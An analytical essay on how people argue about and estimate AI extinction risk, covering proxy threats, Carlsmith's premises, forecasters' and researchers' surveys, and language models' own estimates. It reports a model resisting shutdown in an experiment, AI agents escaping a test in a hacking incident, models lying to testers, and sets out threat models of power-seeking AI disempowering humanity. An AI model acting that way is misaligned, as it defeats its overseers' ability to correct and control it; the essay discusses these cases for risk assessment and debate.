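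Refusing to give a scenario protects the claim from this kind of attack, but it gives the listener no reason to believe that a route to extinction exists. A better reason to leave out technical details is that a complete account of how to kill everyone could help somebody do it, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki keep their analysis "non-operational". The public then has to take some steps on trust, although specialists could examine them in private, as governments already do with nuclear weapon designs.

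One commenter on the Observatory's post suggested first asking roughly how many people an AI could kill at most. A sceptic who answers "a billion" has already accepted most of the extinction scenario and needs to explain what would save the other seven billion. One who answers "none" has no reason to argue about details such as submarines, because they disagree much earlier, perhaps about whether an AI could ever act against its makers.

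## Proxy threats: arguing from nearer harms

A proxy threat is a nearer or more familiar harm that someone offers in place of the final catastrophe. Worried researchers usually offer one to people who doubt that an AI could ever act against its makers, because a story about 2030 does little to convince them. Examples include a company that AI agents have hacked, a teenager who died after confiding in a chatbot, and a model that interfered with its own off switch in a test. Coxon's answer to CNN about Hugging Face used a proxy threat.

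Proxy threats are common partly because the full argument for extinction is often missing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's AI systems could become a catastrophic threat. When a speaker moves from a hacked company straight to extinction, listeners have to fill in the steps themselves or trust that the speaker could.

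### Illustration, evidence and policy target

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into the White House. According to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande was using the test tubes as an illustrative proxy. A written report could have given officials the same facts, but test tubes are easier to picture than an AI takeover.

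An illustration can show the danger in a less extreme form. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* describes a "doomsday virus" instead of the self-replicating nanomachines that some of the most alarmed people talked about in 2023. The blog's author thinks nanomachines would be harder to make. A reader who finds them ridiculous can follow much the same argument with a virus as the example.

People also use proxies as evidence. They argue that if a model lies to its testers about something trivial, a more capable one may lie about something important. A proxy can also be a policy target, when a rule against the near harm would reduce the far one too. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would cover both chatbots harming children and agents escaping.

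A proxy may serve one of these purposes well and be useless for another. *The Terminator* illustrates the threat vividly but is not evidence for it. Better locks on the laboratories that store smallpox would hinder any AI that tried to obtain the virus, but a burglary at one of them would not be evidence about AI. These purposes are easy to confuse because a listener horrified by an illustration may mistake that horror for evidence.

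### Does the evidence carry over?

Three questions help to decide whether evidence of a near harm is also evidence about extinction:

- Do the two have a cause in common?
- Would the near harm come earlier on the same route?
- Would people expect the near harm even if the catastrophe were impossible?

A doctor asks much the same about a cough. Lung cancer causes coughing, but so do colds, so most coughs are hardly any evidence of cancer. Coughing up blood is much stronger evidence, because few healthy people do it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference:

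probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the probability of large layoffs were 99% if AI could cause extinction and 95% if it couldn't. The ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, so news of layoffs should barely change anyone's view of extinction risk. If the probabilities of seeing some behaviour in a test were 60% and 20%, the ratio would be 3 and the result would deserve attention. Nobody knows the real figures, but a rough guess is often enough to tell whether a piece of evidence matters.

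### Five hard cases

Job losses are weak evidence that AI could suddenly take over. Machines have put people out of work since the power loom without threatening the species, so we should expect AI to cause layoffs whether or not it could cause extinction. AI may not even have caused some of the layoffs attributed to it. *how anti ai propaganda hurts the public* describes "AI washing", in which businesses that hired too many people during the pandemic lay them off and blame AI.

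Layoffs matter more to the gradual route, in which governments stop looking after people they no longer need. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls gradual disempowerment and loss of control "natural extensions" of concentrated power and lost jobs. A sceptic can accept that AI will put tens of millions of people out of work and still think the unemployed will keep voting and getting their way. Scepticism is harder to maintain for someone who expects AI to do every job, including those in power stations, chip factories and armies. Such an AI would meet RAND's requirement that it can sustain itself without people.

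Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. If the chatbot behaved as they allege, its makers had trained a system to do something they didn't want and learned of it too late, which is also how a misaligned superintelligence might come about. But less capable software has harmed teenagers too. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur, cites the death of Molly Russell, a British girl, which a coroner attributed partly to the negative effects of online content. Instagram's algorithm had pushed harmful material at her, but nobody thinks that algorithm could have taken over the world.

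A sceptic can accept that OpenAI sold a dangerous product, and even that training produces behaviour nobody intended, but still expect companies to withdraw a bad chatbot as they would a faulty car seat. The case may be better evidence about AI companies than about AI, because a company that releases a product to children before understanding it may do the same with something more dangerous.

How much a cyberattack tells us about extinction risk depends heavily on who ordered it. When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, the AI is following instructions, and criminals did this long before AI could help them. The attack is still some evidence of skills that a rogue AI like Sable would need early on. The Hugging Face attack is also evidence about control, because the agents escaped from their test, although Mitchell's point about the missing safeguards weakens it. A sceptic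 can accept that AI hacks as well as the best human experts and might black out a continent, yet still doubt that it could cause extinction, since a blackout would leave survivors. But the escape makes it hard for her to insist that AI systems never go beyond the limits their makers meant to set.

Help with a biological weapon is the only one of the five proxy threats that could itself become the extinction event. It lies directly on the misuse route, and researchers can measure in trials how much AI helps. Benthall objects that the hazard is the virus, not AI. He argues that if somebody could design such a virus with AI, somebody would probably design it without AI a little later, so people who fear it should urgently concern themselves with public health institutions. He is right about the remedy, which RAND also recommends. But a delay could give governments time to prepare, and the number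 of people who can make the virus matters as well as how soon someone first does.

A sceptic can fear AI-assisted epidemics, and support strict controls on what chatbots may explain, without believing that a disease could reach everybody. Another might accept that people could cause extinction by misusing AI, but still reject the idea of an AI takeover.

The example most closely connected to loss of control is the model that resists shutdown in an experiment. In both cases, an AI continues a task when people want it to stop, and a system trying to take over would have to deal with the off switch early. The doubt is about the last of the three questions. Experimenters write the instructions and the scenario, so a harmless model might resist because it treated one instruction as overriding another, or because it was continuing a familiar kind of story.

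Richard Seymour makes a more basic objection in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). He thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that what researchers call a goal is only a regularity in its output. In his view, it is a mistake to treat this regularity as a cause that can produce further goals, such as gathering resources. He is right that resistance in one staged setting doesn't show that a system would go on to seek power. But a regularity can be dangerous even if there is no goal behind it. For example, a thermostat that reliably undid every attempt to switch it off would be a serious problem in a boiler room.

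A sceptic can accept the experimental result but blame the design of the experiment. Researchers can check this explanation by rewording the instructions and seeing whether the resistance disappears. If it doesn't, the sceptic can still say that current models are too weak to do much harm, but can't say that they always do as they are told.

### Should campaigners lead with nearer harms?

The shutdown experiment is probably the best evidence of the five for loss of control, but it makes poor campaign material. In message tests, people respond most to harms involving jobs and children, which provide the least evidence for loss of control. Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about what to do.

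John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern but "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says protests that draw crowds will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues "symptoms" of an underlying problem, which is a set of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. That diagnosis makes the coalition between people worried about extinction and people worried about nearer harms look more natural than it is, because MIRI's warning about superintelligence applies just as much to a well-governed company.

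The practical argument for proxies is that existential and ordinary harms from AI need broadly similar remedies, as *we are fighting a shared battle* argues. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the slogan "Narrow harms open wide doors". After Molly Russell's death and her father's campaign, Britain passed the Online Safety Act, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. The testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that such campaigns produce would also help against more dangerous systems, although *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes this overlap as its least proven claim.

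Someone who cares only about extinction might have another reason to care about nearer harms. *sociopolitical risks of ai* describes a hypothetical agency that receives a million coherent, rule-abiding submissions written with AI, far more than it can process. None of them is harmful alone, but together they could disable the regulator that would have to deal with later dangers, so preventing the overload would also reduce those dangers.

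California's record gives some support to both camps. In 2025 the state passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. This counts against the fear that legislators who have dealt with one danger will lose interest in the other. But the chatbot law didn't cover catastrophes, so legislators had to write another law for them.

The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI, thinks the campaign against data centres shows how arguing from nearer harms can fail to reduce the danger from AI. Most of the campaign's supporters object to the buildings' effects on their water, electricity bills and surroundings, and few mention the dangers of AI. When a county rejects a data centre, the company can usually build it elsewhere. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would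 delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Masley worries more that voters will see such a ban as the toughest position on AI, so that politicians who support one can claim to have acted while companies keep training dangerous models.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes the whole project in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He told Transformer that he fears an "omnicause", a movement that adopts everyone's complaints about AI and drops the issue of extinction. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whichever groups turn up.

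MIRI objects to proxies because they conceal what the speaker thinks. Its 2024 communications strategy says that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but "in public, they say the watered-down version of the message". MIRI argues that audiences "know when they're being manipulated", and that only the full message could justify measures as drastic as the worldwide halt it wants.

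In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. They had chosen this proxy to seem reasonable, but the official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that he feared a superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map".

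Soares draws a similar lesson from SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Someone who helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and politicians can sense when something is "fishy". He concedes that both could fit the veto to their existing beliefs, so it didn't support one view over the other.

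There is better evidence that candour works on people who have agreed to listen. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that people advised the campaign group ControlAI to focus on "current issues". ControlAI talked about extinction anyway, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and won the support of 112 for its campaign. Soares reports that five of the roughly seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached about their book praised it strongly, though most elected officials declined to comment. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who attend such a talk are already unusual, as the 50% starting point suggests.

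On the other side, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the biggest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with a petition in Pennsylvania. The protest drew about 300 people, while the petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition is much easier than going to a march, so the difference is smaller than the numbers suggest. The two sides' evidence also mostly concerns different audiences. Lawmakers in a private briefing may respond to extinction even while their constituents are thinking about electricity bills.

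Telling each audience what moves it works only while neither learns what the other was told. ControlAI has taken the risk of using one message for both. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public", which safety advocates are now trying to close with social videos. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats failure to discuss the danger honestly as a risk in itself, and cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist.

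Campaigning about a near harm isn't dishonest in itself. Someone can say that he fears extinction most, that he also thinks chatbots shouldn't befriend ten-year-olds, and that a particular bill would help with the second problem. It becomes dishonest when he doesn't care about the near harm or knows that the case for it is exaggerated. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this when they recommend vivid stories like Adam Raine's "regardless of how common they may be", just after explaining that such stories make people overestimate how common the harms are. To avoid this kind of exaggeration, Masley refuses to use misleading statistics about data centres. If people discover that safety campaigners repeated false figures about data centres' water use, they have less reason to believe them about superintelligence, where they can check much less for themselves.

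### Is extinction the sales pitch?

Other critics suspect that extinction is itself a stand-in, which companies use to talk about how powerful their products are. Seymour calls this "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, remarks that the constant fear of losing control is voiced by "the people in control". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says that stories of rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is environmental.

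Serazio and Seymour's argument is about the effects of the researchers' warnings, not the researchers' honesty. Seymour believes Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio thinks a warning can be both true and good advertising. Their argument has some historical support. Transformer notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which warned against the technology, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. Seymour also observes that the danger can become a reason to build, since people who think they are careful may conclude that they should build the technology before someone reckless does.

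It is less clear that fear sells the product. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies' advertisements offer help with tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. Investors may respond differently. 凤凰网科技's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a discussion among TechCrunch's editors in which one suggested that markets may value a company more highly if its models seem dangerous. Another replied that the recent incidents didn't look like careful publicity and gave the impression that companies had not yet mastered their own models. Companies can still make use of an unplanned incident, though. *we should have focused on ai risk communication* calls OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face affair "strategic risk communication", meant partly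 to satisfy regulators and reassure partners.

If a company would warn of extinction just as readily whether or not the danger were real, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its warnings provide no evidence of danger. But the charge of self-interest is weaker against speakers such as MIRI, which has no model to sell and wants governments to shut down frontier AI development. A shutdown would ruin the companies that supposedly profit from MIRI's message.

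A company's statements to investors may reveal more than its staff's posts on X. In September, the TechCrunch editors expected Anthropic to file the prospectus for its share sale within weeks, and one of them joked about how its lawyers would disclose the destruction of humanity as a risk to the business. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company has good reason neither to exaggerate the danger nor to leave it out.

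## Breaking the argument into links and putting numbers on them

An incident such as a hacked company or a model resisting shutdown can make one step of the extinction argument more believable, but to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be right, somebody has to write down every step and say how confident they are of each. Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known attempt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

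### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. He asked what would happen by 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

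He gave each premise a probability:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
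5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He had called the original figure "highly-unstable". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

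The argument ends in humanity's permanent disempowerment, which some or all people might survive. The 5% and 10% figures are therefore estimates of disempowerment, not extinction. Extinction by this route would involve disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than disempowerment.

### Objections to the premises

When Carlsmith wrote, the obvious objection to his first premise was that nobody would know how to build such systems by 2070. That objection is much weaker now, because AI agents already plan and carry out long tasks, and *AI 2027* forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

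Carlsmith himself raised the best objection to the premise about incentives. Companies might get most of what they want from collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or understands its own situation. But millions of software developers now use agents every day, so there is clearly demand for them. People could still keep agents away from the most dangerous jobs.

People disagree more about how hard it is to build safe systems. In a well-known example from Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, put this idea to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds. He argues that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge is unlikely to misunderstand its instructions so badly.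 The usual examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its makers wanted it to open chests.

A model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do with real power, though, and a system can understand what people want without acting on it. Carlsmith notes that a program built to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent, even after it learns what people mean by "good". Thorstad's example still shows that developers no longer have to write human values as a formula, which was once a large part of the worry.

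Thorstad also objects to the claim that AI systems will seek power. Power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power whatever the consequences. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. For Carlsmith's conclusion to hold, an AI would have to care so little about such things that it would disempower all of humanity to achieve its goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds that an attempt to disempower humanity has expected downsides for an AI as well as benefits, and if the downsides are greater, the AI has no reason to try.

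This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that nearly every capable AI would try to take over. It is a weaker reply to Carlsmith, whose argument requires only that some of the systems that many companies will build would try. The downsides of trying would also shrink as a system became more likely to succeed.

People who accept everything so far can still doubt that the damage would grow until humanity lost control. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six storms like Hurricane Katrina. After a disaster on that scale, companies would probably recall products and governments would pass laws, much as the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents. Carlsmith gives the premise only 40% because he takes this objection seriously. But he worries that AI systems may improve too fast for people to learn from each failure, or may behave well until resistance would be useless.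 Careful companies may also fall behind reckless ones if safety is expensive.

The objections to the last premise are philosophical. Some people think AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity, and some philosophers deny that the world is worse if future people never exist. Carlsmith answers that people might one day choose to share power with AI, but that nobody should force it on them. No experiment could settle this disagreement, so the premise differs in kind from the other five.

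### Where the reviewers parted ways

Several researchers reviewed the report and gave their own figures, including Thorstad and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, did the same.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to build | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
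| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to a figure about two million times Thorstad's, yet the two agreed almost exactly about whether anyone could build such systems. Most of the gap comes from two premises. Kokotajlo thought it 750 times more likely than Thorstad did that safe systems would be much harder to build, and 190 times more likely that serious damage would lead to humanity's disempowerment. Debating how quickly AI will improve would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement.

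The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the early premises and much lower probabilities to the later ones. They mostly expected people to bring a dangerous AI under control. Some of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about values rather than prediction, because they gave only 40% to the premise that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

### Barriers, and a list of links

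Carlsmith put nearly everything that could save humanity after a trillion-dollar disaster into one premise. Sienicki and Sienicki divide it up by asking what protective barriers stand between an AI failure and a permanent loss, and why each would fail. For a misaligned system, they name six:

- alignment, which should give the system acceptable aims
- evaluation, which should reveal dangerous abilities
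- containment, which limits what the system can reach
- governance, which should keep unsafe systems out of use
- intervention, which should stop harm that has begun
- preservation or recovery, which should leave people able to survive and rebuild

One barrier can fail while another holds. For example, testers might find a dangerous ability, but the company might release the model anyway because it expects its competitors to release theirs. Some routes bypass a barrier, as misuse bypasses alignment. Even a long list of barriers doesn't guarantee safety, because several of them may depend on the same people or power supply.

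Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probability of extinction, but they explain how somebody could organise one:

chance of a permanent loss = chance of a catastrophe × chance that people fail to avoid a permanent loss in it + chance of a permanent loss without a catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 90% chance that humanity would recover from one. The risk of permanent loss from a catastrophe is then 2%. If gradual disempowerment adds another 1%, the total risk is 3%. Now suppose new safeguards prevent half of the catastrophes, but only ones that humanity would have recovered from anyway. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 10%, and the chance of recovering from one falls to 80%. The total risk of permanent loss is still 3%, though someone who looked only at the chance of a catastrophe would think the world had become much safer.

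Carlsmith's premises fit loss of control, and the six barriers fit a misaligned system best. This plainer list of links also covers misuse:

1. **Capability.** AI systems become able to do what the catastrophe requires.
2. **Deployment with real access.** People connect them to tools, money, laboratories or networks, or the systems obtain that access themselves.
3. **Harmful aims or users.** A system pursues something incompatible with human survival or control, or a person directs it to.
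4. **Failure of oversight.** People don't notice in time, or notice and can't stop it.
5. **Physical means.** Something kills people, or keeps them from power, everywhere.
6. **Failure of recovery.** The survivors die out or never regain control.

RAND's four requirements fall mostly under the third, fourth and fifth links. Carlsmith's first two premises correspond to capability and deployment, and his premise about disempowerment covers most of the last three links. His final premise matches none of the links, because it judges how bad the outcome would be. The links may not come in this order if disempowerment is gradual, since people could lose oversight while the systems were still improving.

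### Multiplying the links

If all six links have to hold, the chance of the catastrophe is lower than the chance of any one of them. Six links at 80% each give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%,

and six at 50% each give 1.6%. Someone can therefore find every step of the story more likely than not and still think the ending unlikely.

The calculation is valid only if each figure is conditional, meaning that it answers the question "how likely is this link, if all the earlier ones have already held?" For two events the rule is

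P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The condition can make an enormous difference. Suppose there is an even chance that the companies and governments in charge of AI will turn out to be careless. If they are careless, each of the six links has a 90% chance of holding, and if they are careful, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each link then has a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. But the links tend to hold or break together, so the true answer is

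0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%,

which is 17 times as high. A person who has seen oversight fail once should expect it to fail again, because the first failure reveals what kind of world this is.

Assuming that the earlier links hold can also lower the probability of a later one, because a disaster might frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith relies on this when he says that people would respond to a trillion dollars of damage.

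Each separate route to catastrophe adds to the risk, so three independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total of about 14%. If they all depended on one event, such as the invention of superintelligence, they would overlap and the total would be lower, though never below 5%. Carlsmith's figure covers a single route, and he describes it as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for that. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was also well above the product of his own figures.

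### Does a long chain make anything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which put his overall chance at about 2%. Before the race was over, Yudkowsky used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Trump went on to win the nomination.

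He argues that people who multiply long chains of probabilities make three mistakes. They forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or they don't adjust it enough when they try to imagine those stages surprisingly succeeding. They overlook other ways of reaching the same result. They also prefer moderate figures such as 50% or 70% to extreme ones, so anybody can make an event look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

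One unexpected victory doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance should happen about one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's better evidence is that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Silver had probably not imagined how strong a candidate would have to be to get that far.

Yudkowsky had held up Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see how often the method fails before anyone called it a fallacy. One person in the discussion recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project had used the method all the time.

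Carlsmith knew of the objection, and tried a version with three premises to see whether the number changed. He again got about 5%, though he had already decided what he thought, so this was a weak test. He also noted that a short argument can hide steps that really are necessary. The superforecasters give some support to Yudkowsky. Their median figures for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%. (Medians from a group don't have to multiply neatly, so this could happen even if every member was consistent.)

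It can help to restate a risk estimate as a probability of survival. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed that estimating a 5% risk of disaster means being about 95% confident that there won't be one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe several ways in which humanity might survive. AI might never become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) welcomes this approach, which begins by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for what could save it.

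Nate Soares of MIRI, who put the risk above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, thinks survival requires the long chain. If six things must all go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving. The same arithmetic as before now leads to the opposite conclusion, so arithmetic alone can't determine which chain to use. Carlsmith's kind of chain fits when one success is enough to save everyone, as it would be if a single disease-surveillance network could catch any engineered virus. If a careful company could solve its safety problems and a careless rival could still destroy the world, one failure is enough to doom everyone, and Soares's chain fits better. Many real situations won't fit either, and Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns about the philosophical limits of such "linear" models of risk.

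### What 10% tells a reader

A reader who sees "10%" still needs to know what event it refers to, by what date, and under what conditions. Hubinger gave more than 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade, while Carlsmith gave more than 10% for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Hubinger's estimate implies far more danger because it covers a worse event and a much shorter time.

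Experience will hardly ever show that such a number was wrong. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%, and humanity survives. The likelihood ratio is

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1,

so ten years of survival would favour the more optimistic person only very slightly. Forecasts of rain have a long record to check them against, but forecasts of extinction have none.

The same number can also stand for very different beliefs. One person may think that every new generation of AI carries a small risk, and that the risks add up to 10%. Another may think there is a 10% chance that MIRI's theory is right, in which case extinction is almost certain, and a 90% chance that it is nonsense. A good experiment on whether training produces dangerous goals could move the second person's estimate close to 0% or 100%, but would barely change the first person's.

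The best-known individual estimates differ so much that an average would mean little. Axios lists 99.99% from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gives no figure but calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Koçak and colleagues compared what LeCun and Yampolskiy said in podcast interviews. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how soon more capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear for each new danger, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages like a spam filter. Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century without a single bug. They disagree mostly about the capability, oversight and recovery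 links.

### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the largest regular survey of AI researchers, which the group ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. One version of the extinction question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

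The researchers' median estimate of the risk was one in twenty, but the mean was about one in six because a minority gave very high figures. A newspaper could accurately report either number. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so neither figure shows how many researchers expect everyone to die.

The organisers worded the question differently for other participants. When they asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median answer was 10%. But losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The researchers seem to have given the event a higher probability because the question suggested a cause, as Tversky and Kahneman's professional analysts did with the invasion of Poland. Another group answered the original question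 with a 100-year limit added, and its median was again 5%.

Critics have also questioned whether the respondents are representative. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The organisers tried to prevent this bias by revealing little about the questions in the invitation. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Those connections are a reason to examine the survey's wording and sampling, but they don't show that the respondents were insincere.

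People can misreport a survey's results even when they have the numbers right. *Introducing LEAP* presents another panel of experts, whose organisers reported one result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The 23% was the panel's average estimate of the share of its own members who would later say that such progress had happened. Readers noticed the error in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, and the organisers corrected it.

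### A tournament for forecasters

Surveys collect quick answers from people who may never have thought about the question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more considered forecasts with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on various dangers, made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams over several months and revised them. The institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

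The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. Individual answers varied far more. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from one in a million or less to 37%.

Months of discussion did little to close the gap between the groups. This may mean that the disagreement is very deep, or that the discussion was poor. One participant later wrote that their subgroup had barely argued, and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in depth. Forecasters have since taken part in smaller, more structured exchanges meant to find out what divides them.

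In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose dates had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. Accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of extinction risk.

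The check weakens the argument that we should prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because they have better records, but it doesn't show that the experts' 3% is right. Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress should raise their estimate for the capability link. However, an AI winning a mathematics medal is very little evidence about whether people could recover from a catastrophe.

### Asking the machines

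Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, five times at each setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied far less than those of the human researchers. In 88% of answers, the most likely main cause was loss of control.

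Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 more experts. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published estimates of this probability, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train the models to answer in a measured way. Agreement among the answers may therefore reflect shared sources and similar training rather than accuracy.

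More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical very cheap model to 13.2% for a very expensive one. This pattern is harder to explain by copying alone. Kauk leaves open the possibility that capable models' estimates reflect some information about their own abilities, but these models may instead have learned more of what worried researchers write. Kauk suggests that researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping published estimates out of a model's training and then asking it the question.

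### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can get a sound probability from past cases, as an insurer does with car crashes, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does with an asteroid's orbit. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and a precise-looking number makes that judgement seem better founded than it is.

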